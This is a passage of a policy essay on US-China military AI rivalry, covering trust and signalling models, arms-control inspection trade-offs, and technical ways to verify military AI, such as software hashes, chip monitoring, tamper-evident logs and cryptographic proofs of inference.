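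Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint research could also let a rival learn sensitive information or plant a hidden weakness in jointly built software. They judge it easier to cooperate on shared protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure or tests of AI systems. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also favours risk management protocols and incident reporting over technical help. Protocols are safer to share partly because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the same reason, they may not do much for a military that can't make its software reliable.

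Another lesson RAND draws from permissive action links is that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. If two governments refuse to discuss safety until they have something specific to share, they may find that neither side knows whom to call.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A technology's usefulness to a rival can also be a reason to share it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader in a race could share its knowledge with the laggard if the laggard agrees to stay out.

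In one model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits and may eventually lead to a breakthrough that gives one of them a lasting advantage. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both. The states can make a pact in which the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. There are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either state breaks the pact, the race resumes.

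Paying the laggard money to stop racing may not work. The leader would keep moving ahead until the laggard could no longer catch up, and could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

But the gap has to be the right size for both states to cooperate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both states prefer the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share. The breakthrough also has to matter enough. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share whatever the size of the gap. And if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, there is no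 gap at which both states will cooperate.

The pact does not always require perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but it may have no reason to cheat if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very damaging. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. This can also work, although a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, which looks the same as cheating. Stafford and Trager test these problems separately, while real rivals would probably face both at once.

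Their historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of these states could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave them bargaining power. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Some studies have found that civilian nuclear help makes states more likely to seek a bomb.

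The treaty is also a poor guide to a pact between the United States and China. It mainly restrained states that were well behind the superpowers, while the superpowers kept their own weapons. A similar pact on military AI would require one of the two countries to accept second place in a technology both consider vital to their security.

### One state, one technology, one disaster

These models describe a race for a single technology, but militaries develop many kinds of AI at once, and a state can be ahead in drones while it is behind in cyber operations. This could make a trade easier, since each side would have something to offer. It also means the race may never end, because a state that wins one contest has to start preparing for the next, and its rival can copy what worked.

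The models also simplify disasters. In the main versions of both race models, a disaster hurts both states equally and ends the race, whereas many real accidents mainly hurt the military that has them. Stafford and colleagues note that aviation accidents killed over 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly changed its aircraft. They find that their main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, because states still gain an advantage in the race by cutting corners. None of the models includes the possibility that smaller accidents teach a military to be more careful before a larger one happens.

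In the models, each state is also a single decision-maker. In a real military, the official who sets a deadline, the engineer who skips a test and the sailor whose boat fails are different people, and the official may never suffer the consequences. A government might accept a safety pact that its commanders ignore, or its testers might want more caution than its leaders do. Kennedy's officials wanted locks on nuclear weapons because the person holding a weapon might not do what the president wanted.

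## How mistrust hides a shared interest

Two governments may both prefer restraint and still race, because neither knows what the other prefers. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) analyses how such states can come to trust each other. His model, which Yoder and Haynes set out in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), has two kinds of state. A security seeker has the payoffs of the assurance game and an expansionist has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so only the expansionist would rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. A state's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being a security seeker.

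### How much trust cooperation takes

Suppose state A is a security seeker and thinks there is a probability *p* that B will make its AI systems predictable. If A does the same, it expects *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*. If A fields its systems fast, it expects *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Cooperating is at least as good when

*p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*).

The left side is what A can expect to gain by cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by being cheated. Solving for *p* gives the trust that A needs:

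*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)].

If *R* is 4, *T* is 3, *P* is 2 and *S* is 0, A must be at least two-thirds sure of B.

| Change to the payoffs | Trust A needs |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Mutual restraint is worth more (*R* rises from 4 to 5.5) | 44% |
| Being cheated hurts less (*S* rises from 0 to 1.5) | 33% |
| Being cheated is no worse than racing (*S* rises from 0 to 2) | 0% |

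A state can therefore cooperate with a rival it barely trusts if it limits what it would lose by being cheated. Suppose two navies agree to keep poorly tested boats out of a strait. If one navy has crewed frigates a few hours away, a rival that cheats gains only a few hours' advantage, so the first navy can take the risk. But frigates that could seize the strait as easily as defend it may worry the rival, because they lower its payoff from being cheated (*S*) while raising their owner's.

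Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that when two states choose at the same time, each must trust the other enough to pass the threshold. If A is 95% sure that B is a security seeker but B is only 50% sure of A, B will field its systems fast. A can foresee this, so it does the same, even though it is almost certain that B means no harm.

### How one misreading becomes a spiral

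States learn about each other partly by watching each other's actions, which they can misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two states that take turns moving first. In their model, a state sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one, but never the reverse.

Suppose both states are security seekers with the payoffs above. Each is 80% sure that the other is a security seeker, and each peaceful act has a 5% chance of looking hostile. A's patrol boat makes a routine turn, and B's radar crew takes it for an attack run. An expansionist was certain to look hostile and a security seeker was unlikely to, so B's trust in A falls from 80% to 17%. B responds by sending out its own boats with fewer restrictions. A doesn't know that B misread the turn, and although it allows for that possibility, its trust in B falls to 28%. Both are now too suspicious to cooperate, and each sees the other's precautions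 as more hostility, so in the model the conflict never ends.

If A can instead see how B interpreted the turn, A understands why B reacted and keeps acting peacefully until B reads its actions correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security seekers will eventually settle into peace in this case. Rivals could therefore benefit from telling each other what they think they have just seen. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, proposes a similar but narrow channel for AI incidents, to establish whether an anomaly is real, faked or spreading without trying to assign blame.

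Disputes over Taiwan already show how differently rivals can interpret the same events. In 2022 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy had not changed and suggested that China's had. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, said that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were changing the status quo. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island that year, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with existing policy, while China considered it a significant escalation.

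Better sensors may help less than expected, because states find a hostile reading more convincing when errors are rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show this in a version of their model where states remember only the latest act. Conflicts end in this version because, after enough rounds, both sides realise that an old misreading could easily have started the conflict, so they try peace again. With the numbers above, they try again every seven rounds, and at least one side acts aggressively in 18% of rounds. If the chance of a misreading falls from 5% to 1%, they wait 30 rounds, and the share of aggressive rounds falls only to 14%. It would have fallen to 4% if they had still tried again every seven rounds.

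Researchers disagree about how common conflicts between two security seekers are. Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that they are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially when states are well informed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold when states meet repeatedly. However, the states in their model care only about the current round, so they never take a risk now to earn trust for later.

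### Signals that an expansionist would not send

Taking such a risk can be a costly signal. Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Being cheated hurts both types, but only an expansionist gives up something it wants by not cheating. So there should be some first step that a security seeker will risk and an expansionist will not.

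Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. In the second round, a "benign" player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if exploited. For a "hostile" player, the first two amounts were reversed. The first-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by a number that varied from game to game, which made the first round more or less important than the second.

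Suppose each player thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is benign. A hostile player who pretends to be benign in the first round loses 33 cents times the multiplier, but gains a one-third chance of making 67 cents later by exploiting a benign partner. That chance is worth 22 cents on average, so pretending is profitable only if the multiplier is below two-thirds. Cooperating in the first round costs a benign player an average of 11 cents times the multiplier, and the chance of later cooperation is again worth 22 cents. So a benign player should take the risk if the multiplier is below two. If the multiplier is between two-thirds and two, cooperation in the first round should reliably identify a benign player.

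The experiment partly supported this. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. But when initial trust was only one-third, 60% to 80% of benign pairs still failed to cooperate at moderate stakes, whereas Kydd had argued that security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, however little trust they start with. The players also knew the exact odds of meeting a hostile partner and saw each other's moves without error, advantages that governments lack.

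Real leaders have sometimes overcome this mistrust. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of steps, many of them unilateral, to loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. An expansionist leader would have been very unlikely to take these steps, and they eventually persuaded even suspicious Western observers that he was not expansionist.

Some obvious signals about military AI reveal little about a state's aims. An expansionist navy could promise to test its AI-controlled patrol boats more thoroughly, because it wants reliable boats too. Withdrawing the boats from a disputed strait for a month would reveal more, because a state that wanted the strait would be giving up a chance to take it.

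### When power or intentions may change

A signal that convinces a rival today may be worthless in ten years. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it fails, a rival might attack before the United States acquires that AI. The paper considers four kinds of costly signal that the United States could send.

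| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow |

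Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs would do little to reassure a rival in this case. An aggressive state that expects to dominate the world has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid being attacked first, so it would accept these costs too. Tying hands could also fail, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and other countries might be unable to punish a dominant power. Escrow is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish, but it is largely untried for this purpose.

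All four are vulnerable to a shift in power. Suppose a state puts assets worth 50 in escrow and could gain 30 by breaking its promise. It has a good reason to keep its word. If new AI raises the gain to 200, the state would do better to break its promise and lose the assets.

Intentions can also shift, because governments change and power may change the people who hold it. Suppose a rival thinks the present American government and each of the next three have a 90% chance of being restrained. The chance that all four are restrained is 66%, just below the two-thirds that cooperation required with the original payoffs.

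Promises about battlefield systems are easier to believe than promises about how a country would use overwhelming power, because there is usually less to gain from breaking them. Patell and Guest expect rivals to need less reassurance even about overwhelming power if they are unsure that the United States will ever gain it. But a new government can abandon any promise, and a navy can remove a boat's limits with a software update that its rival may have no way to detect. Regular talks give each side fresh evidence about the other's intentions, though private assurances prove little on their own because a government can give them without meaning them.

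### What if the mistrust is justified?

Reassurance cannot work if the rival really is expansionist. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that China and Russia are. He thinks Americans wrongly assume that everyone wants stability. In his view, Washington wants to preserve the existing international order, while Beijing and Moscow are building up their forces to overturn it, so a treaty limiting those forces would defeat their purpose. He expects talks to reveal more disagreements than they resolve, although he does not oppose talking.

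In game-theoretic terms, he is describing Deadlock, in which the two sides have no hidden shared interest to discover by trusting each other. He also cites the Soviet record of cheating and the large Soviet missile build-up after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that rivals can reach agreements without trusting each other, as long as each believes the other also benefits. Cheating does not necessarily prevent later deals either. The Soviet Union was violating the missile defence treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk when it negotiated the 1987 treaty banning a whole class of ground-launched missiles. But Russia later violated the 1987 treaty too, and the United States withdrew from it.

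Trachtenberg's argument is strongest against limits on the forces a state would need to change the international order, and weaker against measures to prevent accidents. A government that wants to take Taiwan may still not want a faulty patrol boat to start the war on a day it did not choose. The same two countries can be in Deadlock over the size of their arsenals and in an assurance game over how their boats behave. But a state that uses the risk of an accident to pressure its rival may not want the boats to be safe.

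### Telling fear from ambition

To tell misplaced mistrust from a real conflict of aims, observers need evidence that would look different in the two cases. An arms build-up alone is not enough. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes Chinese fears that American AI could help find China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces and make them vulnerable to attack. A country with that fear has reason to build more launchers even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

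A rival's response to reassurance should reveal more about its motives. If the United States made China's nuclear forces safer from attack, for instance by accepting limits on tracking Chinese submarines, a China driven by fear would have less need for new weapons, while one driven by ambition would keep building at the same pace. The result could take years to appear, since governments plan weapons programmes long in advance, and the United States would bear the risk in the meantime.

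Another kind of evidence about a rival's aims is whether it passes up a chance to exploit the other state when it could expect to go unpunished. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models why cooperation under threat of punishment reveals less. If a state strictly rewards cooperation and punishes defection, even hostile rivals have a strong reason to cooperate, so the state learns little about their aims. A more lenient policy reveals more but produces less cooperation.

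Observers can also compare what officials tell foreigners with what a country's own experts write for each other.

### What Chinese officials and experts say about AI

China's official position is cautious. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It warns of miscalculation and escalation, opposes the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences, and asks that humans be able to suspend weapons at any time. A state that wants predictable systems would have similar aims. But China gave up almost nothing by publishing them, and a country can reject absolute advantage while still trying to get ahead. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts see AI as a chance to overtake the United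 States.

Chinese experts express similar worries in their own journals. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles on AI and future warfare, most by people working for the armed forces or the defence industry. The great majority of the writers feared that faster operations and decisions by machines could make conflicts escalate out of control. Some, like critics of American policy, worried that a race to deploy AI would put untested systems into service.

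CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes many of the same concerns, including the fear that unreliable AI would attack China's own troops and be less effective in war. Those concerns give Beijing reason to want systems that their operators can predict.

In more recent work, Yuan finds Chinese concern that military AI may also be unpredictable to the rival. Neither side can see how the other's AI reaches its decisions, so neither can reliably predict what the other's AI will do in a crisis.

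None of this shows that China's leaders agree. Bresnick warns that the articles are not authoritative military guidance and that they conflict with official doctrine, which holds that China can control a crisis and benefit from it. Guidance from 2013 even describes measured escalation as useful for achieving political goals. If the leadership still believes this, the experts' fears have not yet changed the payoffs it acts on.

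Qi, who teaches at Peking University, takes a position between Kydd's and Trachtenberg's. He thinks suspicion and fear of falling behind are driving the race, but says it is more than a security dilemma because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. If he is right, some of their mistrust is justified. He still sees a shared interest in keeping systems from running out of control.

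### Different ideas of crisis control and transparency

China and the United States also disagree about what controlling a crisis involves. American officials have pressed for communication during incidents. China cut military channels after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and did not answer Austin's calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. According to Bresnick, senior US officials think China combines risky manoeuvres with this reluctance to talk to make American forces change how they operate nearby.

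An essay in China-US Focus argues that crisis management should include both prevention and escalation control, with more weight on prevention. China and the United States could agree on that principle and still want different things. If Beijing takes prevention to mean fewer American patrols near its coast, it may see rules that make those patrols safer as a way to continue them. International Crisis Group (2022) found that the two governments disagreed about whether reducing risk was even desirable, though it saw room for modest progress.

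Transparency is just as divisive. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that China's defence relies heavily on ambiguity about its capabilities and its response to American moves, above all over Taiwan. Mutual openness was difficult in the Cold War, and the centre expects it to be harder with China.

A weaker military can have good reason to be secretive. Suppose China's payoffs are 4 for *R*, 3 for *T*, 2 for *P* and 1 for *S*, so it needs to be 50% sure that the United States will cooperate. If disclosure would help American forces find Chinese launchers, *S*, the payoff from being exploited, might fall to 0. China would then need to be 67% sure. The openness that Washington wants before it trusts Beijing could therefore make Beijing more reluctant to cooperate.

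### Obstacles at home

A leader who trusts a rival may still have reason not to say so. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) explains that a government that seems eager for a deal invites the other side to demand political concessions in return. For instance, the more Washington stresses the importance of a hotline, the more resolve Beijing can show by not answering it. Americans who take that silence as indifference to accidents may therefore be wrong.

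Leaders also face little pressure to accept these drawbacks. Weisiger observes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger of nuclear war vivid, and nothing comparable has happened in recent years.

Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms control agreement without opposition from a significant group in Congress. In their 2018 study *The Ratification Premium*, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that presidents with a reputation as doves have to offer sceptical senators more than hawks do to win approval for a treaty, often by increasing military spending. This could make it harder to reassure a rival, which may not believe that the president bought the new weapons to win votes for the treaty.

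Taiwan makes compromise especially difficult for both governments. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* points out that China's leaders connect the island to the legitimacy of their rule, while many in Washington connect it to the credibility of American alliances. A leader who admits that a drone strayed by accident, or accepts the other side's claim that one did, may look weak at home on the issue where looking weak is most damaging.

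Authoritarian governments can have domestic reasons for secrecy. Egel and Vaynman write that Soviet leaders guarded their military sites partly because they feared that openness to Western audiences would make people at home doubt the Soviet system. In the mid-1980s the leadership decided it needed less secrecy and became more willing to accept intrusive inspections.

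## Why checking military AI is hard

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to inspections because the access that proves compliance can also help the inspecting state win a war. Without that risk, inspection could in principle replace trust, since a state that could see everything its rival did would catch any cheating at once, whether the rival was frightened or ambitious.

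### Enough access to reassure, but not to endanger

In their model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. In each round, A either takes a costly step against B, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers terms for settling their disputes. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then decides whether to try to arm in secret. A successful attempt becomes obvious at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A learns of a failed attempt only if its monitoring detects it, which is more likely if B has admitted monitors.

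In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers better terms in return. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B will comply only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that fails. *S* is the total the deal saves the two states, which is the most A can offer B for complying. *G* is what B gains from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying to get them.

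Suppose B can cheat on the deal by trying to get weapons worth 100. An attempt costs 2 and has a 20% chance of success, so B expects to gain 18 by cheating. The deal saves the two states 30, and 18 is 60% of that, so A needs at least a 60% chance of finding out. A will find out if the attempt succeeds, which happens 20% of the time, so monitoring must catch at least half of the failed attempts. If A's satellites and spies can do that, B does not have to admit inspectors.

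If they cannot, B must admit monitors, and a second condition applies. The deal can hold only if A's gain from attacking B with the information it has collected, plus B's gain from expelling the monitors and arming openly, is no more than what the two can share in peace. Suppose the two states would otherwise fight, and inspections show A where B's radars are weak. The deal can survive if that knowledge is worth 5 to A in a war, but if it is worth 50, A would do better to attack even if the deal gave A all 30 of the savings. B foresees this and refuses the inspections, so A refuses the deal.

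Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In their model, fear of cheating prevents arms control only when the inspections needed to address it are too dangerous for the state being inspected.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes and also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction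 as a sign of hidden weapons. They had some reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before and planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. They failed to limit air and land forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so verification would have required inspectors. But inspections can hurt a state by exposing its weakness to an ally, and Britain refused them for this reason. Its stocks of war material had become "dangerously low", and it feared that if France found out, France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

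The superpowers eased the trade-off once. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. This helped produce the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles. The sensor could not detect every possible violation, but both sides thought it would detect enough.

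Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off recurred among very different states and weapons, though it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. In theory, a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But after what happened in Iraq, a state would have reason to doubt the inspector's neutrality.

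### Proving that an air-defence system will not fire first

Suppose the United States and China agree that the autonomous air-defence systems on their warships will never fire first. Each system tracks aircraft and missiles and can launch interceptors without human approval when there is no time to ask for it. An inspector from the other side boards a ship to check.

| What the inspector needs | What it could establish | What it gives away |
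|---|---|---|
| The code and the trained model | Whether there is a rule against firing first, and what can override it | How the system chooses targets, and a copy on which to practise fooling it |
| Test data and results | How often the system mistakes a harmless aircraft for an attack | What the ship's sensors can detect, and when they fail |
| Rules of engagement | What counts as an attack, and who can change the settings | How close an enemy can come, and how much it can jam, without drawing fire |
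| The update process | Whether the ship carries the version that the inspector examined | How fast the navy can fix a weakness, and where a saboteur could insert one |

Even all four would not be proof. A programmer can easily write a rule that lets the system fire only after an enemy has, but the system still has to judge whether the enemy has fired. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified the plane as an incoming missile, so a rule against firing first would not have saved the crew.

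Testing can reduce this doubt, but slowly. To be 95% confident that the system wrongly fires in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, the inspector would need to see about 30,000 realistic encounters without a mistake. The tests would also have to resemble a crisis, including kinds of jamming that the navy has never faced. Even the owner of a learned system may not know whether it complies, so Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state can always prove its compliance by allowing enough access may not hold. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, conclude that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They contrast this with inspections under the 1987 treaty, where inspectors could tell apart two missiles that looked identical by using a detector to measure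 the neutrons they gave off.

Suppose the inspector is nevertheless satisfied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that an evaluation is useful only if the model in service is the one the evaluators tested. The inspector can check this with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. If the hash of the software on the ship matches the hash of the tested version, the two are almost certainly identical.

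But the navy will want to change the software, because its enemies keep changing their missiles and jammers. Even a small change produces a completely different hash, and the inspector cannot tell from the hash alone whether the navy has corrected a radar fault or deleted the rule against firing first. Retraining the model could also alter its behaviour in situations the engineers did not mean to affect, so the earlier tests would no longer be good evidence of how it behaves. If an inspection takes a month and the navy updates its software every week, the approved version will always be out of date. A navy that promised not to update would have to sail with weaknesses it knew how to fix. The navy could also carry the approved version in peacetime and load another when war seemed close, which is when the promise matters most.

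The navy could make the inspector's job easier by keeping the limit out of the learned software. A physical switch that blocks every launch until an officer turns it would rarely need updating, and the inspector could examine it without learning much about the radar. But the inspection would prove less, because the officer could leave the switch on.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

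Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, so they ask how easily an observer can tell the military and civilian versions apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the versions look alike, inspectors need more access. If the technology is everywhere, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. They classified 24 weapons technologies by these two factors, and some changed category over time.

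| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| They are hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

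The combination of many uses and similar military and civilian versions has been called a "dead zone". In the late 1970s the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Washington refused, but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration had decided that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about other American space systems.

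Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian AI will probably look alike from outside and both armies and companies will use it for almost everything. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies, and it fits some military AI better than others. Vaynman and Volpe class battlefield air defence as easy to distinguish from civilian equipment. A rival could count the launchers on a warship from a photograph, but would find it hard to tell a restrained military system from an unrestrained one, because the difference may be one line in a settings file.

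Better sensors may not solve that problem. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that the Soviet Union had begun to put its military missiles in underground silos, which made them easier to tell apart from its space rockets, which still stood on open launch pads. If they are right, a rival's AI will be easier to check only if its owner builds the restrained version to look different from the unrestrained one.

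Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing what states do with AI instead of what AI they have. This makes most inspection unnecessary, but a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Why states wait

States rarely agree to limit a technology before it is in service, even though both sides might seem to have little to hide or give up at that stage. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, attributes this to secrecy. The leading state hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and the rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how far ahead it is.

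Suppose a state leading in military AI would accept limits if its lead were less than two years. It believes it is five years ahead, but its rival's secret programme is only one year behind. The leading state refuses to negotiate, and learns the truth when the rival's system appears. By then both sides have weapons to protect and are in a race that the leading state cannot win. Canfil finds that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. He tests the argument on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on data about early agreements since 1850.

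Canfil returned to the question in *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026), which Perry World House cites for the point that states want to stay flexible while a technology is new. The centre accepts that the desire for flexibility, the fast pace of change and the role of private companies are real obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear risk, but considers them overstated. It argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. Because absorption is slow, an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that change over years rather than months.

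Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. The rapid spread of Maven gives this claim some support, although having more users does not mean that commanders have changed how they fight.

Perry World House is probably right about agreements on general practices, such as who must approve a launch, because armed forces change those practices slowly. Its argument is weaker for the promise about warships, because a navy may take ten years to adopt an air-defence system and then update its software every week. Slow adoption also does not resolve Canfil's point about secrecy, since a state can misjudge its lead even in a slow race.

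### Monitoring chips and computing

Most recent technical proposals concern the computers used for AI. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses such chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

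Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspectors could visit data centres today. Software that checks a chip's location could be ready soon. It times the chip's reply to a trusted server, and since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Tamper-resistant counters that record how much computing a chip has done would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying the simpler methods on American export controls first, so that they are better tested if a treaty needs them.

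Chip monitoring could show a government that its rival was training a powerful new model, perhaps one meant for command staffs, but it would reveal almost nothing about what that model, or a warship, would do in a crisis. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a ship's air-defence software could run on far fewer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of similar methods, leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips.

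Small numbers also weaken Ansari's argument that chips do not have to be tamper-proof. He reasons that even a powerful state could not physically alter thousands of them one by one, but a navy with 50 warships might have to alter only 50.

Whistleblowers need no new technology to report, for example, that a navy had removed the rule against firing first. But few people may know about a software change. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 39% with 50 people and 5% with five.

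### Logs that nobody can secretly change

A tamper-evident log shows whether a record has been changed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one for data centres. A device on the cables would hash all data going in or out and give the inspecting state only the hashes. That state could later challenge any hash, and the operator would then have to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had altered the data, the hash would not match.

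Random checks work well against widespread cheating. Checking 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000, but only a 0.3% chance if the operator falsifies one in a million. One false record could be enough to hide an order to fire, so inspectors would need to know which records to check.

If engineers could adapt the recording device to a warship, it could log what the sensors reported, which software was running and whether a person approved the launch. A navy whose system had fired by mistake could then support its explanation with evidence, which might keep the rival from treating the shot as deliberate. But the evidence would be available only after the shot, and possibly after the rival had fired back. Sharing it would also reveal how the ship's radar performed. And a navy could disguise an attack as a mistake by feeding the system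 false sensor data beforehand, which the device would accurately record.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device but don't have a working version. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would preserve evidence, but someone would still have to decide whether the recorded activity broke an agreement.

### Cryptographic proofs about a model

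Cryptography might let a navy prove facts about its software without handing it over. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check that a particular model carried out a computation. A navy could use such a proof to show that the approved model, not a secret replacement, had processed the radar data before a launch.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines checks that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a claim, and finds that they run into difficulty when the claim depends on something outside the computer. If an AI system designs a drug, for example, someone still has to test the drug in a laboratory. Similarly, such a check could establish that a model had labelled a radar signal as a missile, but not that there was a missile.

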